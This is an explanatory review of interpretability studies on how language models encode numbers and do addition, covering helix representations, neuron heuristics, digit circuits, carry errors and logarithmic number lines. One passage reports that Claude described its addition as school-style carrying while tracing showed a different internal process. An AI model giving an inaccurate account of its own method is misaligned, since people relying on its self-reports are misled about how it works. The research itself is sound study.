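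In a later preprint, *Cortical localization and dynamics of elementary mathematical concepts*, people rated integers as more similar when they were closer in value, and again linked concepts such as "three", "third" and "triangle". Similarity in meaning was related to activity in a wider brain network that included the intraparietal sulcus. The researchers also used magnetoencephalography, which tracks rapid changes in brain activity by measuring the brain's magnetic fields. By about 230 milliseconds, these recordings contained a code common to written words and symbols, but it mainly separated integers, fractions and shapes.

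## How language models add: the helix and rival accounts, 2025 to 2026

A model can place numbers at human-like distances and still add by a method that no person uses. To find the method, researchers have to follow a sum through the model's layers and interfere with the computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this with GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, three general-purpose models with no special training in arithmetic. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%.

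### The generalized helix

The generalized helix describes the hidden state of a number n as a sum of nine terms:

h(n) ≈ c n + Σ [aₜ cos(2πn/T) + bₜ sin(2πn/T)], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here c and each aₜ and bₜ are vectors with the same dimension as the hidden state. The first term is the line, and the others are the circles.

Kantamneni and Tegmark took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from spikes in the Fourier transform of GPT-J's hidden states. They added a period of 100 because that wave was also strong and because people write numbers in base 10, so this choice was partly an assumption. The spike at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361, possibly because only 360 is a multiple of 2. Because of this sensitivity, they treated the transform as preliminary and relied on later tests.

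To fit the formula, the researchers reduced the hidden states to 100 values with principal component analysis, used linear regression to find the best vectors, and converted the result back to full length. They then tested the fit by patching. Suppose GPT-J is adding 12 and 25. They replace its hidden state for 12 with the helix's version of 37 and measure how much the logit for 62 rises. If the helix leaves out information the model uses, the logit will rise less than when they copy in the actual hidden state for 37.

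They compared the helix with the circles alone, with the first nine principal components, and with a polynomial of degree nine, which is a smooth curve that follows only the size of the number. The table gives the average rise at the best layer in GPT-J, for addition and five other tasks:

| Task | Actual hidden state | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
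| Add two numbers | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| Subtract 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| Divide by 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Find the remainder on division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix outperformed the principal components on addition, subtraction and parity. It did worse on the other three tasks, so GPT-J's hidden states must also hold number information that the helix does not capture.

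The circles alone had 95% of the helix's effect on addition, so the straight line contributes little. Size still matters, because the circle of period 100 gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position. But the polynomial had only 37% of the effect of the actual hidden state. Such a smooth curve can follow either an evenly spaced number line or a compressed one, so neither would supply most of what GPT-J uses to add.

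Other checks make it unlikely that the formula succeeds only because it is flexible. It still worked on numbers the researchers had left out of the fit, and it failed when they shuffled the order of the numbers. Removing the helix's directions from the hidden state harmed addition about as much as removing the whole hidden state.

All of this applies to numbers that the model reads as one token. A model that reads 37 as a 3 and a 7 needs extra steps to combine the digits.

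### Adding 37 and 25 in four stages

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that pretrained models add with the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found in a small network trained only on modular addition. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they describe four stages:

1. GPT-J represents 37 and 25 as helices, each at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, copy both helices to the last token. Most of these heads are in layers 9 to 14.
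3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine the two into a helix for 62.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

On each circle, adding the numbers means adding their angles:

| Period | Angle for 37 | Angle for 25 | Total, less whole turns | Angle for 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 144° |
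| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | 72° |
| 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | 223.2° |

If GPT-J scored answers by the Clock formula and gave the four circles equal weight, 62 would score 4. The numbers 61 and 63 would score only 1.12, but 52 and 72 would score 3.81, because they match 62 on three of the four circles. The number 162 would also score 4, so only the straight line would distinguish it from 62.

GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Forgotten carries probably don't explain the low answers, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency for these to come from sums whose units digits add up to 10 or more. They attribute the errors to the fourth stage, where the scores rise and fall with a period of 10 and are slightly higher for smaller answers.

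The evidence for the stages comes from patching individual parts of the model. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads produced 84% of the effect of patching all of them. With all but about 1% of its neurons held at their average activity, GPT-J answered 80% of the prompts correctly. The inputs to the remaining neurons were close to waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the researchers replaced these inputs with fitted waves, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance.

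The third stage is the least certain. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the model represents the two numbers and their sum as helices, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. They suspect that the model uses the angle-addition identities, though networks can also add numbers on circles by another method, the Pizza algorithm. The helix for the sum fit less well in Llama 3.1-8B, perhaps because its MLPs are gated, meaning each neuron multiplies two signals.

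The straight line in GPT-J's representations of numbers seems too imprecise to explain how accurately it adds, although adding along a line alone would work in principle. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line that explained 99.7% of the variation in these representations, then added positions on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. If the 99.7% refers to how well the line predicts the number, the typical error is about 1.6, larger than the gap of 1 between neighbouring numbers. Circles with short periods separate neighbouring numbers much more clearly.

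### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had drawn a different conclusion from some of the same models. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In their account, models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern, rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

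The paper's main example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when dividing the result by a certain number leaves a particular remainder. Each neuron raises the score of 158 only slightly, but together they make it the highest.

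Nikankin and colleagues found that 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for arithmetic in the middle and late layers. They matched 91% of these neurons to at least one pattern. Accuracy was 95% at first. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern at a time lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a given problem brought accuracy close to zero at every training checkpoint they tested. The model therefore does not seem to have used a different method earlier in training.

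In a sample of 100 problems, those that Llama answered wrongly had more matching neurons than those it answered correctly, but the neurons supported the right answer slightly less. The mistakes therefore don't seem to come from too few rules applying to a problem.

The switching-off experiments show that these neurons matter, but the patterns only describe what activates them. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of pattern by looking at the neurons, and counted a match when the overlap was above 60%. A neuron that responds to a wave could easily pass this test. If it is active only near the peak of a wave of period 5, it will respond to every fifth result and appear to follow a rule about remainders. If it is active near the peak of a long wave, it will appear to follow a rule about a range of results.

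### Two paths for 36 + 59

In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs. The substitute is built from features, which respond to more recognisable properties than single neurons do. They then mapped which features influenced which others as the model answered a particular prompt.

For 36 + 59, the map showed two main paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". The other used only the last digits, combining a 6 and a 9 into an answer that ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model doesn't need a separate step for carrying because the estimate already includes the extra ten.

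The last-digit path relies on features that work like entries in an addition table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The researchers explain that the model needs these features because an ordinary neuron adds its inputs from the two numbers and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a neuron is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for these two sums have the same combined total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it must also be active for at least one of those, although neither makes 5. An ordinary neuron therefore can't detect all the pairs that make 5 and no others in one step, but a layer of table entries followed by another layer can.

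The substitute only approximates the real model, so the researchers tested the map by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6, Claude answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9, and the estimate was mostly unaffected. Suppressing the feature for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the map predicts such changes only roughly.

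The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no written sum. In a list of academic references, Claude used it to predict that volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960 appeared in 1995. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

When asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the tracing found a different process. According to the researchers, Claude learned to describe addition from text in which people explain their working, and separately learned to add. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence that it adds the way people do.

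### A circuit for each digit

Levy and Geva showed that probes can read the units, tens and hundreds digits of a number separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested whether models also calculate them separately. They looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column. A neuron belongs to the units circuit, for example, if it responds similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, which both have 7 + 1 in the units column.

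They then swapped the activity of one circuit between two problems. Llama 3 8B normally answers 578 to 347 + 231. With the units circuit from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer that the account predicts is 573, which changes only the last digit. Swaps produced exactly the predicted answer this often:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
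| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These models read and write a three-digit number as a single token, so the separation doesn't come from how they split text. But the swaps involved many neurons. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the three circuits, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons whose activity varies with a column's digits, and many of those neurons may have no effect on the answer.

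The main experiments used only sums without carrying. In another, the researchers took the units circuit from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and put it into 347 + 231 = 578. The model tended towards 572 rather than 582. The units circuit therefore supplied the 2 but not the carried 1, which must come from elsewhere in the network.

### Which accounts can be true together

The helix and the bag of heuristics are mostly compatible because the helix describes the hidden state and the heuristics describe the neurons that read it. The digit circuits also fit, since Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for even results in the units circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit, though they examined only a small selection of neurons by eye. Claude's two paths resemble the division between long and short waves that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL.

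Nikankin and colleagues say there is no single algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say there is one and that it works by rotation. Which view is right depends on whether the neurons for each period work together to produce the correct angle, and neither study established this. The helix is also an incomplete description. Anthropic's researchers found features for answers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, and a few smooth waves cannot describe the sharp edges of the ranges these answers form.

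The accounts also differ on how models compute the tens digit. Claude appears to get it from an estimate of the whole answer, whereas Baeumel and colleagues describe a separate calculation for each column. When a sum involves no carrying, both methods give the same tens digit, so such sums can't show which one a model uses. The models studied may also use different methods.

### The same addition for months and hours

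The best evidence that neurons work together on circles comes from questions that don't look like sums, such as which month is six months after August. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1-8B answers this by adding 6 to 8, August's number, and that later layers turn the result, 14, into February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle and could find the answer by moving halfway round.

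The two inputs come together in the MLP of layer 18. The researchers could not reliably find the circle of months at the last token in that layer, and it appeared there only in layers 22 to 25. When they copied part of the hidden state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from the question about August into a sum, the model answered 14. This worked more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114. Those answers would be expected if the model uses circles, because 14 and 114 share the same point on every circle whose period divides 100.

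This also explains some mistakes. Llama often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but in 63% of these errors, copying its hidden state into a sum produced the correct total (30 in this example). In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

Feucht and colleagues trained probes for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 on ordinary addition, then used them to change the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers shifted to the month, day or hour that matched the new total, even though the probes didn't include periods 12 and 7, which circles made for months and weekdays would have. The researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size to get this effect, so other information in the model probably counteracts the change.

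The researchers traced the addition to 28 MLP neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each period, and each group's outputs add up to a vector pointing to the right answer on that period's circle. Two of the neurons handle parity, and without them the model gave more weight to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

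On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use their gates to multiply a signal that depends on the starting point by one that depends on the number of steps. The angle-addition identities require products of this kind. On ordinary sums, however, both signals depend on both numbers, so the study doesn't show that Llama calculates the identities term by term. Individually, the neurons look like narrow rules, but together they carry out a rotation, which favours Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, at least for one layer of one model.

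### Carrying before the lower digits are known

Two-digit sums involve at most two carries. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 harder problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. Qwen writes one digit at a time from the left, so it must account for the carry into a column before it has written any digit to the right.

They describe the carry as a continuous quantity, the carry potential. A column's carry potential is the total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the true carry of 1.

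In their theory, Qwen estimates this potential with some random noise and then rounds down. The noise does no harm at 1.51. In 164 + 263 + 372, however, the potential is 1.99, and a small error can turn 799 into 899. If d is the part of the potential after the decimal point, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier, the chance of a wrong carry is:

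Φ(−d/σ) + Φ(−(1 − d)/σ)

The best fit to Qwen's errors gave σ ≈ 0.05, which predicts an error rate close to zero at 1.51, 16% at 1.95 and 42% at 1.99. The errors clustered near whole numbers as predicted, and the formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. The mathematics closely resembles the account of number comparison in which two blurred positions on a mental number line overlap, but here the blur affects the carry rather than the numbers.

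A simpler process could produce errors in the same places. Baeumel and colleagues cite earlier work that found models prepare only one digit beyond the one they are writing. A model that looked one column ahead and guessed the rest would also make errors mainly when the carry potential is near a whole number. The smooth ordering of Qwen's final hidden states by carry potential is better evidence for a continuous signal. Wen and colleagues could also change the digit by moving a hidden state along this ordering, and borderline cases needed a smaller shift. Because they did this in the final layer, this direction may partly represent the output digit itself.

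Wen and colleagues also corrected some of Qwen's mistakes by reading the column total and the carry potential with separate probes and checking that they agreed with the digit. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a version of the check with no tolerance for borderline cases, replacing the probe's estimate of the carry with the true carry raised accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%, while supplying the true column total raised it only to 90.5%. Qwen's main difficulty is therefore the carry, not the addition within each column.

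### Wrong digits in multiplication

The noise theory does not extend to multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the theory predicted error rates less accurately than assuming the same rate for every problem. Multiplication involves several partial products, and the amount carried can be much larger than in addition, reaching 17 in 99 × 99.

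When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. For example, if the correct answer were 1,452, the model would be much more likely to answer 1,472 than 1,462. The rate was 69.5% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 67.9% in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but no better than chance in the Llama and Gemma models. In the two highest columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one.

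Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model keeps track of parity more reliably than of the exact digit, in line with Fourier features. But a circle of period 2 for the whole product would encode only the parity of the units digit. The remainder on division by 20 gives both the units digit and the parity of the tens digit, so the model could be using a circle of period 20, which Feucht and colleagues found in Llama. Since Qwen writes each digit as a separate token, it could also represent the parity of each digit separately. Bolton and colleagues studied only the answers, so they could not distinguish these possibilities.

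### Human methods and human mistakes

People and Claude both seem to use stored results for pairs of digits. A person who has learned the addition table recalls that 6 + 9 is 15, which includes the ten to carry. Claude's table entry provides only the final 5, and the ten comes from a separate estimate of the sum. This estimate is part of Claude's calculation, whereas in the method taught at school, estimating is an optional check.

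The school method also works from right to left, so each carry is known exactly before it is needed. Llama, by contrast, works out a three-digit answer in one pass, and Qwen starts from the left. If people carry by the school method, they should be as sure of the 1 carried from 6 + 9 as of the 1 carried from 9 + 9. Their mistakes should then depend on how many carries they have to remember, not on how close the lower columns come to the next carry, which is what affects Qwen's mistakes. None of these studies gave people the same sums. The models also had to answer without written working, whereas a model that writes out each step can follow the school method.

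People and language models can make the same mistake for different reasons. An answer that is 10 too low suggests that a person forgot to carry, but in GPT-J it seems to come from a circle of period 10. Jamie Campbell found in the 1980s that adults' wrong answers in simple multiplication usually come from the same row or column of the times table, such as 48 or 63 for 7 × 8. The closest finding from Bolton and colleagues is that Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were off by only 1.1% on average, but they used longer numbers and did not test whether the model confused table entries.

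Parity offers a closer parallel between people and models. In the 1980s, Lester Krueger found that people reject a wrong sum or product faster if its parity is also wrong. Llama's two parity neurons similarly lower the scores of answers with the wrong parity. A learned rule such as "two odd numbers make an even number" would be enough to explain the effect in people.

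## Whether the number line inside models is logarithmic or linear, 2025 to 2026

GPT-J adds mostly by using circular representations of numbers, but its hidden states also contain a line on which numbers are ordered by size. Researchers have found similar lines in other models but disagree about how the numbers are spaced. They disagree partly because "linear" has two meanings in this research. It can mean that the numbers are evenly spaced, or that a probe reads them by taking a weighted sum of the values in a hidden state. A weighted sum can produce a number's logarithm as easily as the number itself, so a linear probe can read a logarithmic line.

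### What a linear probe recovers

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes on two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B. The prompts were questions such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?", with numbers from two to ten digits long. Because the numbers covered a wide range, they trained every probe to predict log₂ n rather than n. "Linearly" in the title therefore refers to the probe, which predicts positions on a logarithmic scale. Later papers have often cited the study as evidence for even spacing. Cacioli writes that the study's probes worked better with linear targets than with logarithmic ones, but Zhu and colleagues used only logarithmic targets.

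The probes' predictions were highly correlated with the correct logarithms, but a probe that knew only how many digits a number had would explain 99% of the variation, because the study used the same number of problems for each length. At every layer, less than half of the predictions fell within 1% of the correct number. That is a narrow margin, only 0.014 on a log₂ scale that runs over about 30 units. In Llama-2-7B, predictions from the first layer mostly followed the number of digits. By layer 10 they were close to the true values, and in late layers they became noisier again.

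A small neural network did no better than the linear probe, which Zhu and colleagues took as evidence that the encoding is at least nearly linear. Kadlčík and colleagues disagreed, because their wave probe read numbers better than a regression probe did. The two findings are compatible if a model encodes approximate size on a line and the exact number on circles.

Patching showed that a model may not use the number a probe can recover from its hidden state. In Mistral-7B, a probe can recover the whole number 5678 from the hidden state at its last digit. While the model was adding 5678 and 1234, Zhu and colleagues replaced that state with the one from a run in which the first number was 9999. If the model had used the whole number stored there, it would have answered 9999 + 1234 = 11233. It answered 6913, as if only the last digit had changed and the number were 5679. Replacing the state at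 the first digit instead gave 10912, as if the number were 9678.

The probe's direction still had some influence on the answer. When the researchers pushed the hidden states along this direction in layers 14 to 19, the model gave a larger answer 73% of the time. In one case the answer rose from 6,455 to 12,515. Any increase counted as a success, so the test doesn't show that the model's answers followed a logarithmic scale.

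Probes can also be specific to the form of the text they were trained on. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to predict log₂ n for numbers written as ordinary decimals and in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10². On short artificial prompts, the median error in Mistral-7B was 2.3%. On scientific papers it was 19%, and the probe explained about half of the variation. A probe trained on decimals explained 56% of the variation for scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation explained 34% for decimals. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles in a text may be encoded along different directions.

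None of these probes can establish how a model spaces numbers, because training a probe picks out whatever direction best fits its target. If the hidden states hold enough information, a probe trained on log n will give a logarithmic line and one trained on n will give an evenly spaced line.

### A scaling index for number lines

Principal component analysis doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't use the numbers' values. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) applied it to six models. They gave the models prompts such as "12=12, 1004=1004, 95=95, 103=" and recorded the hidden state at the final equals sign. They took numbers from 1 to 20 and from groups of 40 around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten, then averaged each group's positions along the first principal component.

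Their Scaling Rate Index, β, measures how quickly the gaps between groups grow:

gap between group i and group i + 1 ≈ α × βⁱ

On an evenly spaced line, the gap from 100 to 1,000 is 900 and the gap from 1,000 to 10,000 is 9,000. Each gap is ten times the one before, so the index is 10. On a logarithmic line, these gaps are all equal, so the index is 1. A line based on square roots has an index of 3.16, and an index below 1 means the line is more compressed than a logarithmic one.

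The researchers also used partial least squares, a supervised method that finds the direction most closely related to a target, in this case the number itself. "Order" in the table is the rank correlation between the numbers and their positions:

| Model | Order (PCA) | Index (PCA) | Order of letter strings (PCA) | Order (supervised) | Index (supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 2.62 |
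| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1.93 |

With PCA, all six models scored much closer to 1 than to 10, and Mistral-7B was almost exactly logarithmic. The score for Llama-3.1-8B means little because its numbers were barely in order in the PCA projection. The supervised method found a well-ordered direction in the same model, so that order did not account for most of the variation.

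The supervised scores were higher than the PCA scores in every model. Mistral-7B went from logarithmic spacing to spacing that widens as numbers grow, though its score of 14.87 had a standard deviation of 8.28. AlQuabeh and colleagues trust the PCA results more because the supervised method stretches the line to fit its target. The largest numbers influence that fit most, which favours even spacing. Five of the six models still scored well below 10, which is modest evidence that their lines are compressed.

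Larger numbers often take up more tokens, so the researchers tested whether the order came from length. They replaced the numbers with random letter strings of matching lengths and treated each string as a number in base 26. In Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, the strings were almost as well ordered as the numbers, so length alone could produce much of the number line in these two models. Length is a weaker explanation for GPT-2 Large and Llama-2-7B, where the strings were poorly ordered. In all six models, the first component also accounted for more of the variation in numbers than in strings.

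Length affects the spacing as well as the order. A line based only on the number of digits would put the groups at average positions of about 1.6, 2.5, 3.5 and so on. These are almost evenly spaced, so the line would score very close to 1. The index therefore can't distinguish a model that represents logarithms from one that counts digits.

AlQuabeh and colleagues also asked two Llama models for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries. Using the supervised method, they found that Llama-3.1-8B ordered birth years well (0.84) and populations less well (0.63). The groups were no longer powers of ten, so the index does not mean the same thing here.

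Models may place years on a different kind of compressed scale. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge how similar pairs of years are. Larger models behaved as if they had a reference year, with the distance between years shrinking logarithmically the further the years were from it. Compression on this scale depends on a year's distance from the reference year rather than on the size of the number. An ordinary logarithmic number line would put 1900 and 2000 very close together, because they differ by only about 5%.

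### Twenty-six numbers in three model families

Cacioli's study of Weber's law used representational similarity analysis, which compares whole hidden states rather than positions along one direction. The study covered 26 numbers: 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 90, 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Cacioli put each number in five sentences, such as "The number 30 is a quantity", and averaged its hidden states across them. The study then compared the distances between all 325 pairs of numbers with the distances on an evenly spaced line and a logarithmic one.

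The logarithmic line fitted better than the linear one at all 16 layers chosen for the main analysis, in both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Where the match was strongest in Llama, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic line and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. Cacioli later added Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same result at all 14 layers tested, although its correlations were lower. A version of Llama without instruction tuning had almost identical distances between numbers, so pretraining must have produced them. Cacioli suggests that they come from the frequency of small numbers in text.

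Cacioli also fitted a power law in which a number's position is nᵖ. An exponent of 1 gives even spacing, while an exponent close to 0 gives nearly logarithmic spacing. The best-fitting exponent was about 0.01 in all three models, which corresponds to 1.02 on AlQuabeh and colleagues' index. The paper describes this as more compressed than any human sense. However, the fit may have returned the same value for every model only because 0.01 was the lowest value it could reach.

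Several checks make it unlikely that the distances only reflect how the models handle tokens. In Llama, 25 of the 26 numbers are single tokens, and leaving out the exception made almost no difference. Nouns matched to the numbers for frequency did not form a similar scale. The number of digits uniquely explained 8 to 15% of the variation in distances, while the logarithm explained 55 to 63%.

These checks do not rule out a segmented line, in which each tenfold step has the same length but the numbers within it are evenly spaced. On a logarithmic line, the distance from 10 to 20 is almost six times the distance from 80 to 90, while on the segmented line they are equal. Over the range from 1 to 1,000, the segmented line would still look much more logarithmic than linear. Cacioli acknowledges that the analysis did not include a model of this kind, although it could have used the numbers from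 10 to 90 to test one.

A segmented line would also fit the roughly even rise and the jump at 100 that Kantamneni and Tegmark saw in GPT-J. Korbinian Moeller and colleagues similarly argued in 2009 that children's marks on a number line look logarithmic but fit two straight segments better, one for single-digit numbers and one for two-digit numbers.

### Round numbers hide the circles

Cacioli's set of numbers could be used to detect a compressed line but was poorly suited to detecting circles. The 17 numbers from 10 upwards are all multiples of 5, so they share one point on a circle of period 5. On circles of period 2 and 10, all of them except the number 15 share one point. Only the numbers from 1 to 9 spread around these circles.

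Circles could even have made the line look more logarithmic. With these numbers, circles of period 2, 5 and 10 add distance mainly to pairs that include a single-digit number. On average, such pairs are further apart than other pairs on a logarithmic line (2.7 units against 1.6) but closer together on an evenly spaced line (159 against 264). The extra distance would therefore improve the fit of the logarithmic line and worsen the fit of the evenly spaced one. It couldn't produce correlations above 0.9 by itself, but it may have made the difference in fit between the two lines look larger.

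Cacioli planned to test for periodic patterns only if the smooth formulas fitted badly. They fitted well, so Cacioli did not run the test. But a good fit to a smooth line does not rule out circles, particularly when most of the numbers are round. Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, and Levy and Geva found digit circles in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are closely related to Cacioli's main models.

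The helix studies had the opposite limitation because they mostly used consecutive numbers over a short range, where the last digit changes from each number to the next but few pairs differ by a large ratio. Such numbers are good for finding circles, but researchers can learn little from them about how a model spaces 10, 100 and 1,000.

One vector can hold both codes, because it has thousands of values and the line and the circles can use different directions. Suppose a model places each number at its natural logarithm along one direction, and on a circle of period 10 and radius 1 in two other directions, all at right angles. The distance between two numbers a and b is then given by:

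distance² = (ln a − ln b)² + 4 sin²(π(a − b)/10)

The first term comes from the line and the second from the circle. For some pairs of numbers, this gives:

| Pair | Distance along the line | Distance across the circle | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 200 and 400 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 37 and 47 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 37 and 38 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 37 and 42 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

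Testing this model only on multiples of 10 would show a perfect logarithmic line, while testing it on the numbers from 30 to 50 would show mostly a circle. Linear probes could read log n from the line and the last digit from the circle. The generalized helix has the same structure, except that its line is evenly spaced.

A better experiment would use numbers that span several powers of ten and vary in their last digits, such as 37, 82, 164, 415 and 1,093. Researchers could then fit the line and the circles together and measure how much of the distance each explains. Varying the last digits would also keep the circles from biasing the result towards a logarithmic or a linear line.

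### Weber fractions and mixed units

Cacioli tested the models for a ratio effect by asking them to compare quantities in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", at six ratios from 1.05 to 3. Estimates of the Weber fraction for people usually fall between 0.10 and 0.25. For the models, the results were:

| Model | Correct answers | Weber fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
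| Llama-3-8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 |

Llama and Qwen are within the human range, but the intervals are too wide to show that the models match people. In Mistral, the difference between the quantities predicted accuracy better than their ratio did.

Llama's accuracy at individual ratios looks less human than its Weber fraction. It was right 75.2% of the time at a ratio of 1.05 and 89.2% at a ratio of 3. Under the scalar model described earlier, a person with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would be right about 57% and 99.9% of the time. Llama did much better than this when the numbers were close and much worse when they were far apart. Many of its errors probably have little to do with how precisely it represents magnitude. For example, it may sometimes fail to work out that three dozen is 36.

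Mistral scored 50% when choosing the larger of two numbers written in ordinary digits, because its answers depended on the order of the options. Cacioli concludes that the model can't reliably use its number line for comparison. But the prompt may have caused the failure, since the paper also reports that both main models were at least 97.6% accurate on digit comparisons in a patching experiment.

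Both main models also had logarithmic distances for durations and lengths, yet they scored between 47% and 50% when comparing them. Cacioli argues from this result that a model can have an orderly internal scale without being able to use it. But the questions mixed units, so a model might have to convert a year into days before comparing it with 200 days. In a separate check, the models' hidden states were more similar for different amounts in the same unit than for equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes.

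This makes the results for durations and lengths weak evidence on both points. The models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the amounts. Their apparently logarithmic scale may also come partly from the units, since seconds, minutes, hours and days already run in order of size. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if the check gave this result, but did not run that version.

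### Patching the line

To test whether the models use the line when they compare quantities, Cacioli then shifted hidden states along the direction that a probe had linked to log n, and in random directions as a control. In Llama, a shift along the probe's direction at layer 5 changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, 4.07 times the effect of a random shift. At layer 23, where the distances best matched a logarithmic line, the effect was only 1.22 times that of a random shift.

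The distances in Llama were therefore best organised in a layer where this direction had almost no special effect on comparisons. Cacioli suggests that the late layers may instead arrange numbers to predict later text. The contrast was much smaller in Mistral, where the ratios were 2.85 at layer 13 and 2.29 at layer 22.

The experiment does not show that Llama ignores magnitude in its late layers. The probe overfitted its 26 numbers, so many other directions would have fitted equally well. A late layer might also use several directions, or a curve that a shift along a straight line would miss. The model may also have already moved the relevant information to another token, as GPT-J does when it adds.

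### Bell-shaped and monotonic neurons

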